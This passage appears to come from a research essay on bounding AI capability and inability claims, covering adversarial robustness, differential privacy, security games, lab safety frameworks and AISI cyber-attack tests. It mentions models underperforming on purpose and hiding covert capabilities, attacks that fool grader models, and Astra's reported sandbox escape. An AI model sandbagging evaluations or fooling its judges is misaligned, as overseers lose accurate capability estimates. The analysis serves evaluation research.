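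| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | First | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | Second | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | Second | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | First | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| | Second | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The zeros are based on ten pictures per network, none of which the checker could settle within 1,000 seconds. By the formula for zero successes, the true share could be as high as 26%. But the second network's results are the kind of evidence that capability evaluators lack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks show that it is robust on at most 36.7% of the pictures, and proofs show at least 35.8%, so less than one percentage point remains in doubt. For each proved picture, "no permitted change works" is a bounded inability claim that depends on no unproven assumption.

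The proofs come with lower accuracy, since the second network scores 20 points lower on unchanged pictures. Proofs are still rare at this limit. The best figure in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, from a network with a specialised design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% under a limit on the total change to a picture.

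### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make their changes invisible, and couldn't find one. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes many of the pixel values by far more than the limit of 8.

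They tested this on the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which had survived every attack within its limit. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier was robust on 0% of the pictures. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It used no information about the classifier and needed a median of six queries to succeed.

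An attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and defences that reduce ordinary accuracy make it easier. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' first network mislabels 26% of unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures, so the attack takes about four tries on average. Their second network, which is provably robust, mislabels 46%, so the attack takes about two.

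Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees on this point in the same paper. He argues that security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can find and repeat them, so it may be worth accepting more ordinary errors to remove the predictable ones. The choice depends on how often attackers are present. In one earlier comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

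Other critics think the same limit is too high. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple software detects AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 so easily that the attack would rarely succeed in practice. The limit wasn't based on a study of attackers, which helps explain why it fits few of them.

The defenders' reply resembles Rogaway's case for simple, pessimistic definitions. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who is allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against a realistic attacker. A fixed limit on the size of changes also let researchers compare methods and measure progress. Rando and colleagues add that the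 problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that people who can't solve a precise problem have little hope of solving a vague one. Gilmer and colleagues accept part of this, since the number of papers shows how much a measurable rule encourages research.

The reply defends the research well but does little to justify calling the results security. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the small-change problem as a toy whose solution might carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions mostly optimise the toy problem's measure directly and don't carry over.

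Capability claims would lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a safety rule requires that a model stay incapable of some task after fine-tuning on 16 examples. Developers would learn to build models that resist fine-tuning on 16 examples, and an attacker would use 500. The limit in a capability claim should therefore come from a description of some attacker, and evaluators should also test beyond that limit. Gilmer and colleagues suggest using some kinds of change only to test a classifier, not to train it. Evaluators could likewise keep some elicitation methods secret from the developer.

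### A guarantee against unlimited computing

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006, as *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) recounts. A publisher adds random noise to the results, and the definition says how much difference one person's data may make to them. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one person's record and any set E of possible outputs,

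Pr[M(d) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε limits the ratio between two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds that limit. In the cryptographic definitions, ε was an advantage.

Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person gives the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite with probability ¼. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes than from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 3, ε is about 1.1, and δ is 0. If an adversary takes each answer as true, it is right three times in four. Its advantage in the distinguishing game is ¾ − ¼ = ½, and no method does better.

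Extra computing doesn't help the adversary, because the definition covers every set E. Any program that reads the published output and answers "yes" or "no" divides the possible outputs into two sets, and the inequality applies to both. There is no key to search for, since the noise has destroyed the information. *Differential Privacy* (2014) adds that the guarantee holds whatever the adversary knows, even if it has every record except one. Publishing more weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε for separate releases add up. In the earlier notation, differential privacy therefore needs a limit on q but not on t.

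Privacy researchers can't require an adversary's advantage to be negligible, as cryptographers do, because then nobody would learn anything from the data. Villa and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier that tells cats from dogs. They assume that an adversary who sees the trained model has probability at most ½ + a of guessing which of two versions of a training example the model learned from. The proof swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" on one training picture at a time. Each swap can change the model's behaviour only slightly, but after all n swaps the model should give the opposite answers. Its accuracy is therefore at most ½ + na. If a is negligible, the classifier is hardly better than guessing. With 50,000 pictures, the bound has no effect unless a is below 1 in 100,000, so a useful classifier can still provide some privacy, but it can't make the adversary's advantage negligible.

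### What does an ε of 19.61 mean?

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 counts and announced an ε of 19.61, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the figure made many people doubt that the data were protected at all. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) works out what this ε means for an adversary who has to tell two versions of one person's record apart.

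The Bureau started with a different kind of guarantee, suited to the type of noise it used, then converted it into a single (ε, δ) pair. The table shows the adversary's highest chance of recognising the second version for each allowed rate of false alarms when the record is really the first. The last column is an estimate from the noise itself, and it matches an independent simulation.

| False alarms allowed | Limit from the published pair | Limit from the original guarantee | Estimate from the noise |
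|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9999% | 70% | 49% |
| 5% | over 99.9999% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | over 99.9999% | 96% | 84% |

All three columns describe the same data with the same noise. The published pair is true, but so loose that it excludes practically nothing. The figure of 19.61 also depends partly on the order of calculation. The Bureau converted the guarantees for persons and for housing units separately, then added the rounded results, 17.14 and 2.47. Combining the guarantees before converting them gives 17.44.

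Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found the same problem with models trained on private data. In one case, an adversary allowed a 10% false alarm rate could detect at most 61% of the people in the training data, but the reported ε and δ suggested 99.95%. They also showed that a system with ε = 8 can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 if their δ values differ. A lower ε may also reflect only a better analysis of the same system. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, point out that improved analysis has sometimes cut the ε of an unchanged system by orders of magnitude.

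A token budget and a success rate form a similar pair. "Fails at 10 million tokens" and "fails at 50 million tokens" aren't comparable without a published curve of success rate against token budget. Measured capabilities err in the opposite direction from ε, because better elicitation raises an unchanged model's score, whereas better analysis lowers an unchanged system's ε. In both cases, readers may mistake an improvement in method for a change in the model or system.

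People disagree about how to fix the reporting. Gomez and colleagues want a different single number, μ, which describes the whole curve almost exactly for many practical systems. Terada and colleagues object that μ can be loose for other kinds of noise and that readers can't compare it with ε. They would instead report an equivalent ε for each false-alarm rate. For the census, that ε is 4.25 at a rate of 1%. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) asked for nine categories of information, including the mechanism, how it is deployed, the results of practical privacy tests and the unit of privacy, meaning whose or what data count as one record.

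That last item can determine how much protection the guarantee gives. If a hospital treats each visit as a record, a patient with 30 visits has far less protection than the stated ε suggests. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, argue that using the definition well requires answering some of the messy questions it was supposed to make unnecessary. The census guarantee also depends on which datasets are compared. It covers only pairs with the same state population totals, because the Bureau published those totals exactly. Anyone stating a capability claim has to make similar choices about what counts as one attempt and one task, and these choices can matter as much as the numbers.

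### A security game for a whole AI system

Villa and colleagues' AIOracle comes closest to a cryptographic definition for general AI. Its training has several rounds, and in each, one algorithm selects data from a huge source and another updates the model. The algorithm that answers prompts also receives a context, such as the application's instructions, documents or the output of tools. On/off flags limit the adversary, and most of them correspond to a kind of access discussed earlier.

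| Flag | What the adversary may do | Nearest equivalent for an elicitor |
|---|---|---|
| see_model | Examine the model after a given round | Having the weights |
| black_box | Send prompts and read the answers | A public interface |
| inject_learn | Alter the training data in a given round | Fine-tuning |
| inject_infer | Write the context | Building the scaffold |

The full game goes as follows:

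1. In each round of training, the game selects the data. The adversary proposes a replacement, which the game accepts only if inject_learn is on for that round. The model then learns from the result.
2. After training, the adversary examines the model or queries it, if the flags allow.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and a context. If inject_infer is off, the game discards the context.
4. The model answers. A test called φ (phi) returns true if the answer is correct, useful and harmless, in which case the adversary loses.
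5. A second test, ψ (psi), looks for trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. If it finds none, the adversary wins.

Even without an attack, the system will sometimes give a bad answer. Villa and colleagues call it p-complete if its answer passes φ with probability at least p whenever an efficient algorithm that hasn't seen the model picks the prompt and context. They define the adversary's advantage as

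Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 95% and an attacker makes the system fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 25 points.

The subtraction separates the harm done by the attack from ordinary unreliability, but it makes unreliable systems look more secure. If p is 40%, an attacker who wins every time has an advantage of just 40 points, and a system with p = 0 is perfectly secure by this measure because an attack can't make it any worse. Anyone who copies this approach should publish both probabilities, as with uplift.

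Villa and colleagues use the game to get something like a reduction. They combine a "creative" system that proposes answers with a "boring" one that filters them, and prove that any attack on the combination yields an attack on one of its parts. If an attacker can make each part fail at most 10% of the time, they can make the combination fail at most 20% of the time.

Capability claims could use the flags almost unchanged, with a different winning condition, but would need to add numerical limits. The adversary's only computing limit is polynomial time, which means little for a single model of fixed size. No flag limits how many prompts the adversary may send or how much training data it may alter, so an elicitor with ten fine-tuning examples and one with ten million have the same settings.

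### Who decides that the attacker has won?

In an ordinary security game, a program can decide the winner by comparing the adversary's guess with a hidden bit or checking whether a forged signature is valid. Villa and colleagues only assume φ. This is enough for their proofs, but an evaluator must run the game to measure the advantage, and step 4 can't be run as written. The test for trivial wins has a similar gap when the adversary can alter the training data, because Villa and colleagues say which information ψ should use but don't give a general rule for it.

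Evaluators often replace φ with a language model that grades the answers. Rando and colleagues describe three weaknesses of such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack on the model may also fool the judge. And a defence can filter its answers with the same judge that will later grade them, which guarantees a perfect score whatever the answers contain.

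The errors of even a fairly good judge limit how small a probability a claim can state. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, and the judge passes every success but also 5% of the failures. The measured rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, and about five out of six reported successes are false. An elicitor who searches for high scores will make this worse by finding answers that the judge passes but that don't do the task.

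For tasks that no program can check, a panel of experts or an experiment may have to replace φ. A capability claim should name the checking method the evaluators used and give its error rate.

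## How safety frameworks and law describe the attacker's means

Developers often make capability claims because a rule requires them to. The largest companies have written safety frameworks, which list capabilities that call for extra precautions, and governments have begun to turn these frameworks into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

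The exact numbers in the laws measure the computation used in training. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. These numbers determine which developers have to follow the rules but set no limit on the resources an attacker may use once the model exists. California leaves large developers to define and publish their own capability thresholds, so the companies' wording matters a great deal.

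### Thieves with a budget

The most explicit limits come from work on a related problem, preventing the theft of model weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC. Each class covers operations about as capable as those of a reference team.

| Class | Reference team | Time | Budget up to |
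|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with broad security skills | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | $10 million |
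| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The definitions also cover what the attackers have before they start, such as attack infrastructure, an insider's access or the legal protection of a state. Bernstein and Lange likewise wanted cryptographers to count an attacker's preparation.

Nevo and colleagues match each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand most operations of class OC3. The claim concerns a bounded adversary, so a theft by a hundred government hackers wouldn't refute it. NIST defined its categories for encryption in a similar way, by comparison with a reference attack. But a cryptographer would use numbers instead of "probably" and "most". If "probably" means an 80% chance, and ten OC3 groups try independently, the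 chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The evidence is also different because it consists of expert judgment about known methods of attack. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report lists 38 such methods and estimates how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. A new method could therefore invalidate a security level without any change in the defences.

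Skill, staff, time and money all rise together in these classes, so a novice with a million dollars doesn't fit any of them. The classes also measure operations in human labour, and AI agents are changing what that labour costs. In the later RAND test, an agent needed less than $20 to solve challenges that nearly every human participant had failed to solve. An operation that would take a professional several weeks may now cost far less than $10,000.

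RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to secret research ideas, which somebody can leak in a short conversation. It covers 44 methods of attack and again matches five security levels to five classes of attacker. RAND calls this framework "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the protection a secret probably needs against a given attacker, but leaves others to decide which attacker to defend against.

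In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its main security standard, ASL-3, no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biggest danger was large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but the amendment made "meets ASL-3" a weaker claim, regardless of the company's actual defences.

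### Whom the company thresholds name

Capability thresholds also describe people, though in less detail. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for new weapons covers those with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, and assumes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses it if the team no longer needs to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

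OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole laboratory process with suitable equipment and no human help.

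The test in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is whether the model's help to "low to medium resourced actors" would add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage each success does. In principle this is the right quantity for deciding on precautions, but an outsider who disagrees with the result can't tell which of the three figures to dispute.

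OpenAI and Anthropic define help as uplift over a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares its funded team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the large total of many small uplifts from going unnoticed. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two dates, so the same model provides more uplift by OpenAI's standard than by Anthropic's. A fixed baseline also gets harder to reproduce every year. Ordinary web search now often includes AI answers, so giving a comparison group a search engine isn't enough to recreate the conditions of 2021.

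Neither company states how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". A reader therefore cannot tell from either document whether a model that raises a novice's chance of making a known weapon from 1% to 3% has crossed the threshold.

The thresholds for automated AI research contain numbers. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, ninefold in total, a doubled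 year would bring 81-fold.

Anthropic has needed several attempts to get this definition right. The version of February 2026 described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in April. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed steady but would have slowed dramatically without AI. People found both ambiguities because the wording was precise enough for them to identify two readings.

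### The decision about Astra

OpenAI's decisions about a model called Astra show how a company applies a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems", with tools but "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

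On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter security for work involving Astra and said that OpenAI would revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

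The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed the previous model while using fewer tokens, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

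One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI must have judged that the results would carry over to others. Its announcement gives no budget, number of attempts or success rate for the expert tests. It does give one detail about access, which is that the published benchmark results are for a version available to approved defenders rather than the default product.

The missing figures matter less here because OpenAI decided that the model *had* the capability. Working attacks are strong evidence, and if the company was too quick to call them Critical, the main downside was some delay and extra security. If it had used the same evidence to announce that Astra fell short of the threshold, outsiders would have needed the budgets and the number of attempts to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough. The August announcement sensibly puts the burden of proof on the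 claim of inability. OpenAI tightened security when it could no longer support that claim, without waiting for proof of the capability.

### How hard evaluators have to try

The frameworks set thresholds and also contain instructions for elicitation. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. If it suspects a model of underperforming on purpose, it can use a cautious upper estimate instead, but the framework gives no method for calculating one.

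OpenAI also requires a new assessment when a change in access makes the old one inapplicable, for example when customers become able to fine-tune a model. Inability claims should follow the same rule.

Anthropic's early policy mentioned using 1% of compute, presumably the model's training compute, for elicitation. It also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company replaced both with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries.

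Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its public record of the policy that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, where the tester takes several answers and keeps the best, and asking the model to reason step by step. Both take little compute compared with 1% of a training budget, so setting that budget had not prevented poor elicitation. The result also depends on how well the elicitor uses the budget.

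METR's elicitation guidelines of early 2024 dealt with quality more directly. METR asked evaluators to examine why a model had failed and to separate spurious failures, such as refusals or faulty tools, from those that reflect a real lack of ability. Many spurious failures indicate that the score is too low, even if the evaluator doesn't know what a larger budget would achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, published a report on capability assessments in 2025 that also describes good practice without setting a common budget.

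The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes adjusting the compute the model uses during a task, giving it tools and scaffolds, and fine-tuning it. Their elicitation must at least match what misuse actors could realistically do, where such actors are part of the risk, and how they expect customers to use the model.

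This is close to a cryptographer's approach, because the effort depends on a described adversary, but the developer supplies most of the description. One company might assume a lone attacker who can use 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and another might assume a group that can use 50 million. Both could say they had matched realistic attackers, but by AISI's estimates the time horizons they measured for the same model could differ sevenfold.

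Anthropic applies a more testable standard to its safeguards. It aims for an internal team that finds more ways around them than all its bug bounty participants combined. Such a team would be a bounding adversary that the company can compare with at least some of the attackers it represents, namely those who take part in the bounty programmes. Nobody has an equivalent measure for elicitation.

The table below shows which limits each set of rules contains. "Stated" means the rules give a figure or a category definite enough for a tester to apply. "Implied" means a reader has to infer the limit from a more general phrase.

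| | Compute | Preparation | Attempts | Access | Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | Implied | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Anthropic | Implied | Implied | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| OpenAI | Implied | Implied | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Google DeepMind | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| EU code | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |

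Safety frameworks and laws are clearest about who the attacker is. They are least clear about how many times the attacker can try and how often an attempt has to work, though these two limits can determine whether the same model is nearly useless to an attacker or quite reliable.

### The argument about vague wording

Anthropic removed its figures for elicitation because specific methods go out of date as research advances, and because evaluators couldn't yet predict how large a safety margin they needed. It also stopped committing to particular tests in advance, since these might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. In the 2026 rewrite of its framework, it dropped fixed lists of precautions for future models, calling them "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, in whatever form suits the model.

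A vague threshold is also harder to game. If a rule set the limit at a 20% success rate with 10 million tokens, a developer could aim for 19% or test with a scaffold that wastes tokens. The history of image classifiers suggests this is a real danger.

Critics reply that vague rules don't commit a company to anything. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for High safeguards "super vague". The standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which the post points out would describe what any dangerous model needs equally well. The post also notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

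Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

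Precise rules at least let people notice when a company breaks them. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It could report these lapses because its policy specified a three-month deadline and a sixfold margin. If the policy had required only a strong argument, no one could have identified lapses this specific.

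Other critics think the rules are too specific. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another blog post, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that somebody has named and can measure. This objection and the complaint about vagueness can both be right, because a company can make its list of dangers too narrow and its standard for dealing with them too loose.

The arguments for vagueness are stronger for thresholds than for test results. A threshold has to remain applicable as new scaffolds and attackers appear and computing gets cheaper. A report describes a past test, so the token budget and number of attempts it gives stay correct. Publishing these figures also doesn't give developers a fixed target to aim just below, provided that the rule itself contains no such figure.

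STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow it should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited its performance and how much the results varied between runs. They should also give a human baseline, or explain why there is none, and state what results would have changed their conclusion. Readers could then compare the evaluators' effort with that of the attacker they are worried about, even if the developer had a different attacker in mind.

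Companies may already have the most useful numbers. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a capability level. It calls these scores "indicative thresholds", but its framework doesn't list them. If OpenAI published each threshold with the result, outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rule. It could then change the threshold for the next model to make it harder to train towards a known score.

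## Capability claims written with explicit bounds

When two organisations publish different scores for the same model, readers often can't tell why. The research organisation Epoch AI got different FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, allowed more compute during the test, or run an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later set of 290. Epoch AI couldn't say which, because it had no part in OpenAI's tests. If both had stated the limits of their tests in the same form, anyone could have checked which of these differed.

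### The general form

A capability claim with explicit bounds can combine the parts of a cryptographic definition with the conditions that AI evaluators have found to matter. The form below is built from the work described so far, and no organisation uses it as a standard.

> As of a given date, model M succeeds on tasks drawn from D with probability at least p, while people or programs without the model succeed with probability b. The elicitor has access O and feedback F, uses a named method that costs at most S to prepare, and makes at most q attempts per task, each using at most t of computing.

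The limits t and q come from concrete security. S is included because Bernstein and Lange showed how misleading a definition can be if it ignores preparation. The requirement to name the method follows Rogaway's treatment of hash functions, in which an attack must be something somebody can write down. D covers the tasks and the rule for scoring them. O covers access to the model and to whatever it works on, such as a company network. F is whatever the elicitor uses to tell that an attempt has worked, such as a program that checks proofs. When q is more than one, success means at least one attempt works, which helps only an elicitor who can recognise a successful attempt.

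The matching inability claim replaces the named method with every method:

> As of a given date, no method that anyone knows, or could develop for at most S, makes model M succeed on tasks drawn from D with probability greater than p, given at most q attempts per task, at most t compute per attempt, access O and feedback F.

In both claims, the tasks are drawn at random after the elicitor has finished preparing, so nobody can put the answers in the prompt. Someone worried about misuse will mostly want an inability claim with p = b + ε for some small ε, which would mean that the model adds almost nothing to what people can already do.

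### Why the full claim is a curve

For a fixed model, set of tasks, access, feedback and date, A(S, t, q) is the highest success probability that any method within the limits S, t and q can reach. Raising a limit can never lower A, because every method allowed under the old limit is still allowed under the new one. For example, a method that can be prepared within S can also be prepared within 2S. The same argument applies to t and q, because an elicitor may stop early, and to access, as long as the new access includes the old.

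A method can do worse with a larger budget. Suppose an evaluator measures scores of 20% with 1 million tokens, 45% with 10 million and 40% with 100 million. Someone with 100 million tokens can stop after 10 million, so the best attainable score at 100 million is at least 45%, and the evaluator should report that figure.

Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate capability. If 20 scaffolds each have a true success rate of 30% and an evaluator gives each one ten attempts, there is a 62% chance that at least one will succeed six or more times by luck. The evaluator should pick the best scaffold on one set of runs and then measure its success rate on fresh ones.

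Because A can only rise as the budget grows, each claim covers more than its own budget. If a model succeeds 30% of the time with 100 million tokens, it can do so with 200 million. If no method gets above 1% with 10 million tokens, none does with 5 million. Those two claims would leave the success rate between 10 and 100 million tokens unsettled, and the evaluator could narrow that gap with a test at 30 million. Evaluators can rarely map A across all three budgets, but they can plot success against one, as the seven-benchmark study did for tokens, and state the other two.

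### Three published claims

The form is easier to judge on real claims. In AISI's first test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 mathematics problems. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects.

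In the table, "recoverable" means a reader can work out the bound from the announcement or from reports about it. "Missing" means those sources don't give it, though a longer technical document may.

| Part | Network attack | Mathematics run | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | Stated | Version missing | Stated |
| Tasks D | Stated | Number stated, selection missing | Stated |
| Probability p | Stated | Recoverable | Stated |
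| Baseline b | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Method | Instructions stated, scaffold missing | Prompts stated for ten results | Missing |
| Preparation S | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Computing t | Stated | Average stated, limit missing | Setting stated, amount missing |
| Attempts q | Stated | Prompts per paper stated, runs per problem missing | Missing |
| Access O | Stated for the network | Missing | Safeguards stated, tools missing |
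| Feedback F | Recoverable | Missing | Missing |
| Date | Stated | Stated | Recoverable |

All three leave out the baseline and the preparation cost, so none of them can be turned into a statement about uplift.

### The Last Ones

AISI calls its simulated company network The Last Ones. Its first result becomes:

> As of April 2026, the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones with a probability between 7% and 65%, in one attempt of at most 100 million tokens. The testers tell it to attack and give it access to the network, which nobody defends.

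The range is the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 65%, three or fewer successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time. The lower end is below the 9% given earlier because this range splits the 5% allowance for error between both ends, while the earlier calculation applied all of it to the lower end.

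The interval matters even more when the attacker can try again. Ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 30%, as worked out earlier, but only about a 50% chance if it is 7%.

The newer checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 attempts give an interval from 26% to 88% for its success rate. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic gave this checkpoint to its partners, so the first checkpoint's result is for a different model from the one they received. AISI also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first Mythos checkpoint, so it has the same interval.

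The comparison with earlier models is less clear than "first model to complete the attack" suggests. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, completed it in none of ten attempts. If the two models had been equally good and three of the twenty attempts had succeeded, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Mythos Preview also averaged 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, which is further evidence of a difference between them.

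AISI ran two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million tokens, a third of the smallest budget on which any model has completed the attack. GPT-4o's progress had levelled off by then, which is some evidence that more tokens wouldn't have helped it. Four other older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, got five runs each at 100 million tokens, and none succeeded. A model that fails all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, so these results don't prove that the older models can't complete the attack.

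Token limits can also hide an ability on single tasks. When limited to 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's separate collection of cyber tasks on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

Changing the unit of t can change which model performs better. The Decoder reports that ten experts at the security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview. For the same number of tokens, the model found software flaws with a precision that XBOW called unprecedented. But Anthropic had said that it could cost five times as much as an Opus model. For the same money, XBOW often got equal or better results by letting an agent based on GPT-5.5 work for longer. The claim that Mythos Preview is the best at finding flaws is therefore reasonable if t is measured in tokens, but doubtful if it is measured in dollars.

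XBOW also varied what Mythos Preview could access. The model is unusually good at reading source code, but removing the running system hurt its results more than removing the code did, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A claim that mentions only "access to the software" would obscure this difference.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

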